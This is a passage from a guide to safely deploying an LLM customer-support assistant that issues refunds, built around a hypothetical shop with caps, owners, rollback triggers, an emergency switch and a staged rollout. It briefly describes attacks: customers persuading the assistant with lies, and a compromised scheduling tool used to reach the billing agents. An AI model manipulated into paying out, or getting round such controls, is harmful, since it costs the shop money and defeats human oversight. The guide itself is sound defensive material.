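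The formula also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt. If people can keep trying until something works, the share of attempts that succeed will rise, but the cap on each refund will stay the same. This is a good reason to spend on limits before filters, at least where money is the main thing at risk. The harm from a leaked medical record or instructions for a weapon can't be capped in this way.

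### A support assistant that can issue refunds

A hypothetical online shop handles about 20 refunds a day, averaging $25 each, and wants to automate them with an assistant built on a model it accesses through an API. The assistant would read messages from strangers, look up orders and move money. Under Meta's Rule of Two, an assistant should not have all three of these properties in one unsupervised session.

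OpenAI compares such an assistant to a human support agent, whose employer expects some customers to succeed with lies or threats.

The Five Eyes agencies describe another way such a system could fail. A company connects a third-party scheduling tool to its support agent without properly reviewing the tool's privileges, and an attacker compromises the tool. The support agent keeps relying on permissions it checked at start-up, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Filtering customers' messages would not prevent this attack, because it comes through the tool. The shop should check permissions at every call and keep the refund software separate from everything that doesn't need it.

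Some refunds don't need a model. If the shop refunds delivery charges on late parcels, ordinary software can compare the promised date with the courier's record and pay automatically. Nothing a customer writes can change the result. The assistant then handles only claims that need some judgement, such as those for damaged items.

For those claims, the model passes the refund software an order number and a reason. The software works out the amount, checks that the order belongs to the signed-in customer and hasn't already been refunded, and pays only to the original payment method. A persuasive message could still lead to an undeserved refund, but it couldn't send the money to another account or raise the refund above the order's price.

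The shop makes its head of customer service the risk owner and assigns an owner to each layer. The figures are examples, and another shop would choose its own.

| Layer | Owner | Limit | Trigger for rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, with the provider's refusal training | Head of engineering | One tested version, with no automatic updates | A new version fails an attack test that the old one passed: restore the old one |
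| Filter on customers' messages | Security lead | Sends suspicious chats to staff, with at most 1% of harmless chats among them | More than 2% of harmless chats in a weekly sample: restore the previous settings |
| Access to orders | Data protection lead | The signed-in customer's orders only | One lookup of someone else's order: disconnect the order database |
| Refund software | Payments lead | $50 an order and $1,000 a day without approval | One payment outside the rules: switch off the refund tool |
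| Staff approval | Support team manager | Refunds from $50 to $200, with at most 30 requests a day for each reviewer | Staff approve more than 1 in 20 planted false claims: staff handle these refunds without the assistant |
| Monitoring | Security staff on duty | An alert when automatic refunds reach $700 in a day | Nobody answers within 30 minutes, or the logs stop: pause automatic refunds |

The daily limit is twice what the shop normally refunds in a day, which leaves room for a busy day. If an attack went unnoticed for a three-day weekend, automatic refunds could cost the shop at most $3,000. The risk owner can decide whether that is acceptable without guessing how often the filter will fail.

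Most of the triggers depend on broken rules, money paid or test results, so that an annoyed customer can't switch off refunds with one suspicious message. The filter's trigger needs care because a group of pranksters could set it off by flooding the filter with odd but harmless messages.

The duty manager can stop the assistant at any hour. The NCSC warns that stopping the AI process may not be enough, so the shop's emergency switch also cuts the assistant's network access and its connection to the model. Customers then see a contact form and wait for a person to reply.

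The shop introduces the assistant in four stages:

1. The assistant suggests a decision, and staff make every refund themselves.
2. The assistant prepares each refund, and staff approve it.
3. During office hours, the assistant issues refunds of up to $20 without approval.
4. It issues refunds of up to $50 at any time.

If all 20 daily refunds go through the assistant, it takes 15 days to collect 300 decisions. Staff compare these with their own decisions and look closely at any the assistant got wrong. The shop moves to the next stage only if the software rules worked every time and the assistant's errors cost less than the staff time it saved. After a rollback, the shop returns to an earlier stage and repeats the attack tests before trying again.

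It is debatable whether this arrangement follows the Five Eyes advice, because the caps keep the financial risk low but customers' names, addresses and purchases may count as sensitive. The shop can reduce that problem by giving the model only what it needs to judge a claim. For a broken lamp, that is the item, the price and the delivery date, so the software can leave out the customer's name and address.
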